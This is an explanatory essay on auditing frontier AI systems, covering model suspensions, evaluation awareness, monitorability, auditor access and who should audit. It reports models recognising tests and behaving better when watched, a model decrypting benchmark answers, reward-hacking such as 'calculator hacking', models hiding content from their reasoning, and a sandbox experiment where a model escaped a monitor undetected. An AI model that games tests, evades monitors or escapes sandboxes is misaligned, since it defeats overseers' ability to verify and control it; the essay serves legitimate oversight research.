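A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers faster than an airline can bring its aircraft home. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) reports that the models came back with new safeguards. Anthropic's log for 1 July mentions only the restored access and links to a statement, so an auditor would have needed more than the log to know what had changed.

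According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic indicated that the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards against hacking. Before the launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, and found none. Anthropic described the new problem as narrow, so the two findings may be compatible. Either way, a safety assessment from 9 June needed another look on 12 June because of new information about the model.

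The order had a similar effect to grounding an aircraft, but followed a quite different process. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* explains that a review board first decides whether an unsafe condition exists, and the agency typically publishes a proposal before the final rule. The directive then tells operators how they must fix the problem. Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's concerns. An AI safety regulator would need the power to act as quickly, but it should publish its reasons and the conditions for restoring access, leaving out details that would help attackers.

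Regulators cannot withdraw model weights from use once people have downloaded them. Aircraft have registration numbers and known owners and are hard to fly in secret, whereas anyone can copy a model file, rename it and run it on a private computer. A regulator could order large cloud companies to stop offering the model, and the developer could publish a safer version, but neither step would remove the copies already in use.

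Downloaded weights give an auditor one advantage because the original file never changes. Anyone can repeat a test on it years later, and a finding about what the model can do remains true of that file. But attackers may discover new techniques, and users can retrain their copies or connect them to new tools. The auditor therefore has to finish before release and assume that some users will remove the safeguards.

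## What if the audited system can tell it is being tested?

Even a recent test is misleading if the model behaved differently because it was being tested. Auditors in other fields seldom have to worry about this. A car crumples against a laboratory barrier much as it would against a wall, and an aircraft stalls at the same speed whether or not a test pilot is flying it. An auditor who samples 25 access approvals also has little reason to worry, because staff handled those requests before the auditor picked them. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known exception, because they did react to being tested.

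### Two Volkswagens on the road

Regulators used to measure a car's exhaust only in a laboratory, where the car drove on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had engineers from West Virginia University measure three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

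In September 2015, after regulators had pressed it for more than a year, Volkswagen admitted that its cars had software that detected laboratory emissions tests. The software looked for signs of a test, such as a steering wheel that hardly moved, and ran the pollution controls fully only when it found them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The European Union has since added road measurements to its approval tests.

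Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software, and outside researchers later found the instructions in its code. AI models seem to learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and their weights contain no code for an inspector to read. The cars also broke the limit on almost every trip, so measuring two was enough, whereas a model might misbehave in only one conversation in several thousand.

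### How easily models recognise tests

In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and identify which came from tests. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each of six groups of standard tests, and 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of its mistakes were on real conversations in which people were trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

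*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 746 test and real records and scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level in a few months.

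These studies measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. Models mention being tested much less often unprompted. In OpenAI's tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 identified nearly every record as a test when asked, but it had said so in its reasoning during the tests only 26.8% of the time. In the other cases, it may not have noticed or may not have written it down.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

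Recognising a test distorts an audit's result only if the model then behaves differently, and there is evidence that some models do. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, which suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test. Apollo Research, which tested the same model, could not rule out that its low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", according to Fortune (2025).

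In a more recent blog post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in an artificial environment designed to tempt models. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

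The strongest evidence against a simple comparison with Volkswagen is *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, and giving it a false purpose changed them in the opposite direction. A model may therefore fail a safety test because it has misunderstood what the testers want. The sentence in peralice's experiment also told the model what was being measured, so the two findings may be compatible.

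A model can behave better or worse in use than in tests, so someone has to measure the gap. An auditor can't just assume that the model is somewhat worse in use and add a safety margin.

Tests of ability can also fail when the model recognizes them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model identified a web research benchmark while taking it, then found and decrypted the answers. Its score in those cases did not measure how well it could research a question.

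### Who appears to be asking

An auditor might affect a test just by using a work email address. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported in *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) that models respond differently depending on who seems to be using them. They created 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented employees of the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They supplied each identity through an email address and a short memory file in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

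The tasks stayed the same for every user. The models had to predict what they would do in an ethical dilemma, estimate their chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to borderline harmful requests.

The average effects were small. When the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident about its own behaviour and 1.5 points less confident about solving problems than with ordinary users. Its grades were also 0.11 points lower out of ten. Invented employees of those people's organisations had a similar but smaller effect. A few individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its behaviour fell by 5 points.

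According to Krywko's summary, AI laboratory employees received more cautious answers, but not on every task. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests from Askell as suspicious, and gave more substantive help. A model could therefore be more permissive with an auditor whose name it recognises than with the public.

The researchers repeated two of the tasks on 24 models from six families. Askell's name lowered confidence in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Older models often mentioned the user in their reasoning; Claude Opus 4.5 did so 30% of the time. The latest Claude and GPT models did so less than 3% of the time, although the user's identity still affected their answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, mentioning the user 63% of the time.

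The study mostly measured what models said about themselves and how they graded, not how they performed in critical tasks. Pilot tests with more objective answers found no effect. The study is therefore weak evidence that models would hide dangerous behaviour from an auditor. But it is a good reason for auditors to use ordinary-looking accounts and repeat some tests under different names, much as nursing home inspectors make unannounced visits.

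### Reading the model's reasoning

Auditors can check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs that it has recognised a test, but this is becoming less reliable. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on 2 December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

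凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the main figures. The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing down its working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep doing this over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models do this without instructions.

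In another experiment, the institute told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. A monitor watched their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% figure excludes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The institute tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off.

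In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A developer can compare this rate with the rate in ordinary use, and a large difference suggests that the test looks artificial. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied a new language model, uses this method but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Auditors should therefore take mentions of testing seriously, but shouldn't be reassured by their absence.

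### Watching ordinary use

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to do roughly what the West Virginia engineers did. He told Krywko that auditors need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". When a problem shows up in real use, the public has already been exposed to it.

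OpenAI's method of simulating deployment partly satisfies both. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the resulting conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. The researchers then counted failures in the new replies and compared the results with what happened after release.

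The forecasts were generally within two to five times the true rate. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service, which engineers may be able to fix. The same method would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, so it can find at least some new problems early.

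But conversations with an older model can't show how people will use a new one, and a sample of them may not include very rare failures. Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files and tools that change. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had enough background information, an AI judge could not tell the results from real ones.

Outside auditors usually have no access to recent private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for such old data. But for the kinds of failure most connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others.

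Steinhardt's objection is strongest for dangers that have not yet occurred, since auditors have to invent situations to test for them. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that it may be impossible to stop models from recognizing some of these tests. If nobody yet lets a model run a power station, for example, a model that finds itself in charge of one has good reason to suspect a test. Auditors need invented tests for such dangers and samples of real use for common failures, and should have less confidence in the invented tests.

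### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of test recognition in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic found such signs in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, 16% of a test involving destructive actions, and under 1% of real conversations. These methods can detect recognition that the model never mentions, and are the nearest equivalent to reading Volkswagen's code.

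These methods are much less precise than reading code, though. Researchers have to infer what a pattern of activations means, and suppressing it may affect more than they intended. Some of Sonnet 4.5's extra misbehaviour might have come from such side effects rather than from a belief that the situation was real. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* found that current methods could not distinguish scheming from merely trying to please the researchers. Hobbhahn sees no clear way to make test recognition less common without the risk of making it less visible instead. Most outside auditors also lack the access needed to examine a model's internals.

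### What a behavioural test can still support

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims by how well they hold up when tests differ from real use. Claims that a model can do something hold up best, because one success proves them. Claims about how often something happens are weaker, and a claim that a rate is below some limit may be the opposite of the truth.

| Result of the test | What the auditor can conclude | What needs other evidence |
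|---|---|---|
| The model wrote a working attack program | It can write one | How often it would do so for customers |
| The model failed to write one | This test did not bring out the ability | Whether it lacks the ability |
| The model deceived users in 5% of runs | It sometimes deceives in such tests | How often it deceives in real use |
| The rate was below the permitted limit | It met the limit in the test | Whether it meets the limit in real use |

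Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in use:

ED = P(test) − P(use)

In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the permitted limit is 10%. If other evidence suggests that the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in use, ED is −20 points. The rate in use is then 5 − (−20) = 25%, well over the limit.

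If a model may be able to tell it is being tested, auditors need to report its rate of misbehavior in obvious tests separately from its rate in realistic situations. Suppose they use equal numbers of each. A model that misbehaves in every realistic situation but never in an obvious test has an average rate of 50%, and so does a model that misbehaves half the time in both. Running more of the same tests wouldn't distinguish the two, because both averages would stay at 50%.

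A test that is deliberately harsher than normal use can support a stronger conclusion. When testers turn off the safeguards and tell a model to cause as much harm as it can, as the British institute did, the result may be an upper limit on the danger in ordinary use. This works only if the model really tries, and the high refusal rate in the sandbox experiment shows that it may not.

Many of the controls around a model, such as firewalls, don't behave differently when tested. The less an auditor can trust a model's behaviour in tests, the more the audit should focus on whether these controls would hold if the model misbehaved. For the model itself, auditors should repeat their measurements on real use after release, and a certificate could lapse if the results differed from the test results by more than an agreed amount. OpenAI has started tracking this difference for its own models, according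 to Hsu and Arnesen.

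## How much must an auditor be allowed to see?

An auditor who wants to check a developer's internal controls, or how its model behaves with real users, needs information that only the developer has. Aviation authorities can demand such information by law, and security assessors obtain it by contract. AI auditors have mostly had to rely on what developers chose to show them, but in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

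### By law and by contract

A company with an FAA production certificate must let the agency inspect its factory, technical data, quality system and products, and watch any tests needed to check compliance, including tests at suppliers. An airline captain must give free access to the cockpit to an FAA inspector who shows the right credentials. The agency can also subpoena documents and witnesses, and can suspend the certificate of an airline that withholds required records.

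Security assessors have no such rights. A penetration tester may attack only the systems in the signed scope, and a SOC 2 auditor asks management for evidence about a system that management defined. But if management doesn't provide it, the auditor can qualify the opinion, decline to give one or withdraw, and customers who expected a clean report will want to know why. Access by contract can work well as long as someone the company needs to satisfy is waiting for the result.

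Legal powers are of little use to an inspector who doesn't know what to ask for. The FAA could have demanded the results of Boeing's 2012 simulator session on MCAS if it had known about them. So an auditor also needs enough everyday contact with a company to learn which questions to ask.

### Four kinds of access

Suppose a developer claims to have removed a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens. An auditor with black-box access can ask about pathogens and see the model refuse, but the refusal alone doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or still in the model.

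Gray-box access also lets the auditor see some of what lies behind the outputs, such as the model's raw reasoning or a version without filters. If the answer appears in the reasoning before the model refuses, the claim that the model lacks the knowledge is false. White-box access lets the auditor retrain the model briefly on harmless related material. If the knowledge comes back quickly, the developer probably hid it rather than removed it. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, training records and staff, so the auditor can find out whether the developer filtered the training data.

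| Access | A claim it can verify | A claim it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model can write a working attack program | No secret phrase sets off hidden behaviour |
| Gray-box | The model itself refused a request, without help from a filter | The written reasoning contains everything that led to the answer |
| White-box | A safeguard survives a stated amount of retraining | The company uses this same model internally |
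| Outside-the-box | The safety team approved a release before launch | The safeguards would stop a skilled attacker |

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses dangers from internal use and weaknesses in the company's procedures, and that the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo sells evaluations and would gain from deeper access. But the attack on Hugging Face supports its argument, because even a perfect test of OpenAI's public models could have missed the unreleased model that caused most of the damage.

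### What the AI Assurance Levels take on trust

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose indicate how much an auditor has to take on trust. Like Common Criteria levels, they measure how thorough the examination was, so an auditor working at AAL-4 could conclude with great confidence that a company was careless.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Access needed | Status in January 2026 |
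|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company says | Some non-public information, mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says | More non-public information, including about risks across the company | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Few assumptions | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that could hide a serious deception | Enough to rule out such a deception | Not yet feasible |

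Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the developers closest to the state of the art. They consider the upper two levels infeasible for technical and organisational reasons, and want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund research and trials.

At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be sure that the company had not edited its logs, handed over a better-behaved model than the one it uses, or trained another on undisclosed computers. A financial auditor who doubts a company's bank balance can write to the bank. An AI auditor has a harder job because usually nobody outside the developer holds a separate copy of its training records, although a cloud provider's bills could at least show how much computing power the developer had rented.

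Auditors also need a safe way to handle what they see. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, and that an AI model could summarise information too sensitive to share. Other industries already use the first method. The second would require the auditor to trust the summary, which is awkward if the developer supplies the model that writes it.

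### METR's desks at Anthropic

Evaluators had some experience of deeper access before this autumn. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing "employee-like" access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started. The company also uses the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

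METR's six-member team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories the two sides agreed on in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

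### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
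| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model, training records and alerts |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests |

Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an auditor because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

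Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms of access. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

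OpenAI sees the report before publication and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. It can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

The most troubling term bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that such a model tended to break into other companies' systems, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the finding, but the public would not. After July, such a finding is among the things outsiders most need to know.

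Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but says they fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the access as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. As a result, Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Apollo has the right to explain such limits publicly, so readers of an inconclusive report could still learn which refusals made it inconclusive.

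### Twice as fast, but on what evidence?

In the first large test of deep access, METR assessed whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). If AI greatly accelerates AI research, a company's models could become much more capable before outsiders have time to react.

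METR worked on its assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, staffing and AI use, but it could decline individual requests.

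Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

Some of the evidence is public. METR used an index that combines many benchmarks and found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. A reader with only these figures could reasonably believe that the pace of progress had hardly changed or that it had nearly tripled.

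METR's conclusion drew on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But it admits that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but the terms it announced in October limit redactions to certain categories. The next assessment should show whether those categories are narrow in practice or again let Anthropic remove most of the best evidence.

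The access was still valuable. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Readers of the public report alone could not have known how close the private estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

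More access would not have settled everything, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR mostly used free tokens from Anthropic to analyse the data. This was practical for a small team, but the company under audit was supplying one of the audit's tools, so METR should check a sample of that analysis by other means.

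### Who decides what is secret?

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It described the redactions in METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic could have both safety and commercial reasons for this, since a method that doubled the pace of its research might do the same at a less careful company. But it would also want to keep such a method secret if it cared only about profit, so outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

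Giving secrets to auditors also creates another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models. In May others searched its systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. These incidents are a good reason to keep sensitive material on the developer's own computers, but not to stop auditors from reading it there.

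In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Developers could then learn from one another's safety methods, scientists with less to gain from rapid progress could help set standards, and outsiders could judge whether the evaluators had done their work well. Cotra thinks that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, and that investigators should therefore concentrate on producing new evidence.

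This last point is a serious problem for any audit that offers only a verdict. A financial auditor can keep the working papers private because the accounting rules are public and other accountants know roughly what the auditor did. METR had no established method for measuring research acceleration, so its readers needed to see the evidence more than an investor needs to see an auditor's files. Some redactions are still justified, but a developer with a commercial interest in the result shouldn't have the final say on them.

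### Papers and people

Auditors can learn a lot from documents. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of how employees used AI. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too crude to show much about the overall risk. METR still agreed, partly because of its own tests, that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

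Documents don't help with what people never wrote down, or with records that the auditor doesn't know exist. An auditor who asked the OpenAI leaders handling the July outage for every relevant file might have received nothing about the agents' message board, because those leaders did not know about it. A conversation with someone on the team that saw the board in May could have led the auditor to it.

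People's accounts are unreliable, so auditors need records to check them against. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

Employees also have to feel free to talk to assessors. In the autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*). Even if the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees cautious with outsiders. OpenAI could reassure them by stating in writing what they may tell an assessor and promising not to punish them for it.

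At present, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Requiring some corroboration is reasonable, since a SOC 2 auditor wouldn't rely on an employee's word alone. But the SOC 2 auditor would look for records, and wouldn't need management's agreement to report what an employee said. OpenAI decides which records Apollo sees, so it has considerable control over both ways of confirming a finding.

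### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares METR's staff with the resident examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks. Both groups work on site, read confidential records and see the same employees every day.

Bank supervision also shows that examiners who work inside an institution can come to identify with the people they examine, and may not notice problems or challenge them. After the 2008 financial crisis, an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to banks. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office, although dozens of examiners worked inside the bank.

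METR may be more exposed to this danger than a bank examiner. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that accounting rules would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, and that it has too few people for the job. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the August report is some evidence that it can still criticise its host, though it came only months after METR moved in. It would help to rotate the staff and to have colleagues who never work at Anthropic review the conclusions.

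The larger difference is legal. American examiners may look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice and remove its managers. METR has none of these powers, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR does have. Doing so would embarrass Anthropic, but it might prefer that to a sufficiently damaging report.

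Bank examiners also publish much less than METR does. They normally keep their findings about a particular bank confidential, which is tolerable because the regulator can act on them in private. METR's main way to put pressure on Anthropic is to publish, so redactions weaken it far more than confidentiality weakens a bank examiner.

The British House of Commons committee responsible for business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on research acceleration. Anthropic declined, saying that publishing the redacted material could speed up other developers. The committee's chair replied in a letter of 4 December that Anthropic could still share the report in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

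A law could supply the missing powers while leaving the daily work to organisations like METR. It might require a developer to keep its assessors for a fixed term, let them give a regulator their unredacted findings in confidence, and have the regulator settle disputes over redactions. Competitors wouldn't see the developer's secrets, which would meet Anthropic's stated concern, but the developer would no longer be the only one deciding who could see them.

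## Who should do the auditing, and who should pay?

Anthropic chose the evaluators who now work inside it, and OpenAI chose its own evaluators. In most industries, companies also pay the auditors they choose, which gives auditors a good reason not to upset their clients. A government could do the auditing itself, but it may lack the staff. If it picks the auditor instead, it may have few candidates.

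### Four kinds of auditor

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares four kinds of auditor. The table simplifies that comparison and adds who normally pays.

| Auditor | Chosen by | Usually paid by | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public inspector | The government | Taxpayers or an industry levy | Legal powers, and no client to please | Slow to hire and expand |
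| Auditor appointed by a public body | The public body | A levy or the audited company | Specialist knowledge without owing the job to the company | Slow tendering |
| Auditor chosen by the company | The company | The company | Quick to hire | May lose the client by reporting bad news |
| Internal auditor | The company | The company | Knows the product and sees problems early | Managers control the auditor's career |

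Internal auditors have the same conflict of interest as the Boeing employees who checked the company's designs on behalf of the FAA. Raji and colleagues cite Google, which parted ways with internal researchers who had criticised large language models, which turned out to be central to the company's plans.

Public inspectors don't have that conflict, but they can miss problems they don't test for. The US standards agency NIST tested facial recognition software for years without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. It began doing so after outside researchers independently published an audit. According to Raji and colleagues, NIST had been missing error rates up to 100 times higher for Asian and African American people than for white men.

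A company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. British financial regulators, for example, can order a bank to pay for a review by an outside expert and can pick the expert themselves, which leaves the bank much less chance to shop around for a lenient reviewer.

### Where nine industries draw the line

Stein and colleagues studied nine audit regimes to find out when governments do the auditing themselves. Eight are American, and the ninth is the European Union's regime for large online platforms. For each, they looked at who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

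Four factors make up what they call criticality: how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. They also considered market concentration, public interest in the risks, and how specialised an auditor's skills must be. They rated each factor low (1), medium (2) or high (3) and took the average.

| Regime | Average score |
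|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 |
| Aviation | 2.43 |
| Medical software | 2.29 |
| Large online platforms | 2.00 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 |
| Financial products | 1.50 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 |

Public bodies are most involved in auditing industries such as nuclear power and aviation. An accident at a nuclear plant could harm people who never dealt with its owner, and a report on the plant's weak points would be useful to an attacker. Checking an aircraft requires test flights and factory visits. Both industries also have few companies, so a government can examine each one closely. There are far too many radio devices for officials to test, the tests are routine, and a bad device does limited harm. Private auditors therefore collect and judge the evidence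 for these devices, and the government supervises the auditors.

Aviation auditing is less public than its score suggests, because manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking under delegated certification. A government can be in charge of every stage and still see little of the evidence firsthand.

Some of the ratings rest on rough substitutes. For example, the study measured uncertainty partly by how many pages of international standards an industry has. It measured market concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. For AI it had to assume the shares, giving two companies 25% each and four companies 12.5% each:

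2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875

That is higher than the study's figure for nuclear power, 1,500, but it is an assumption and not a measurement.

AI's overall score ranges from below that of power grids to above that of nuclear plants. People can therefore use the scoring to determine who should audit AI only after deciding how dangerous AI is, which is what they disagree about most.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies, or experts they appoint, carry out the most sensitive model tests, such as checking, with access to a model's inner workings, whether it can help with weapons. Private auditors under public supervision could examine governance and security and run standard black-box tests. Public money and industry fees would together fund the audits.

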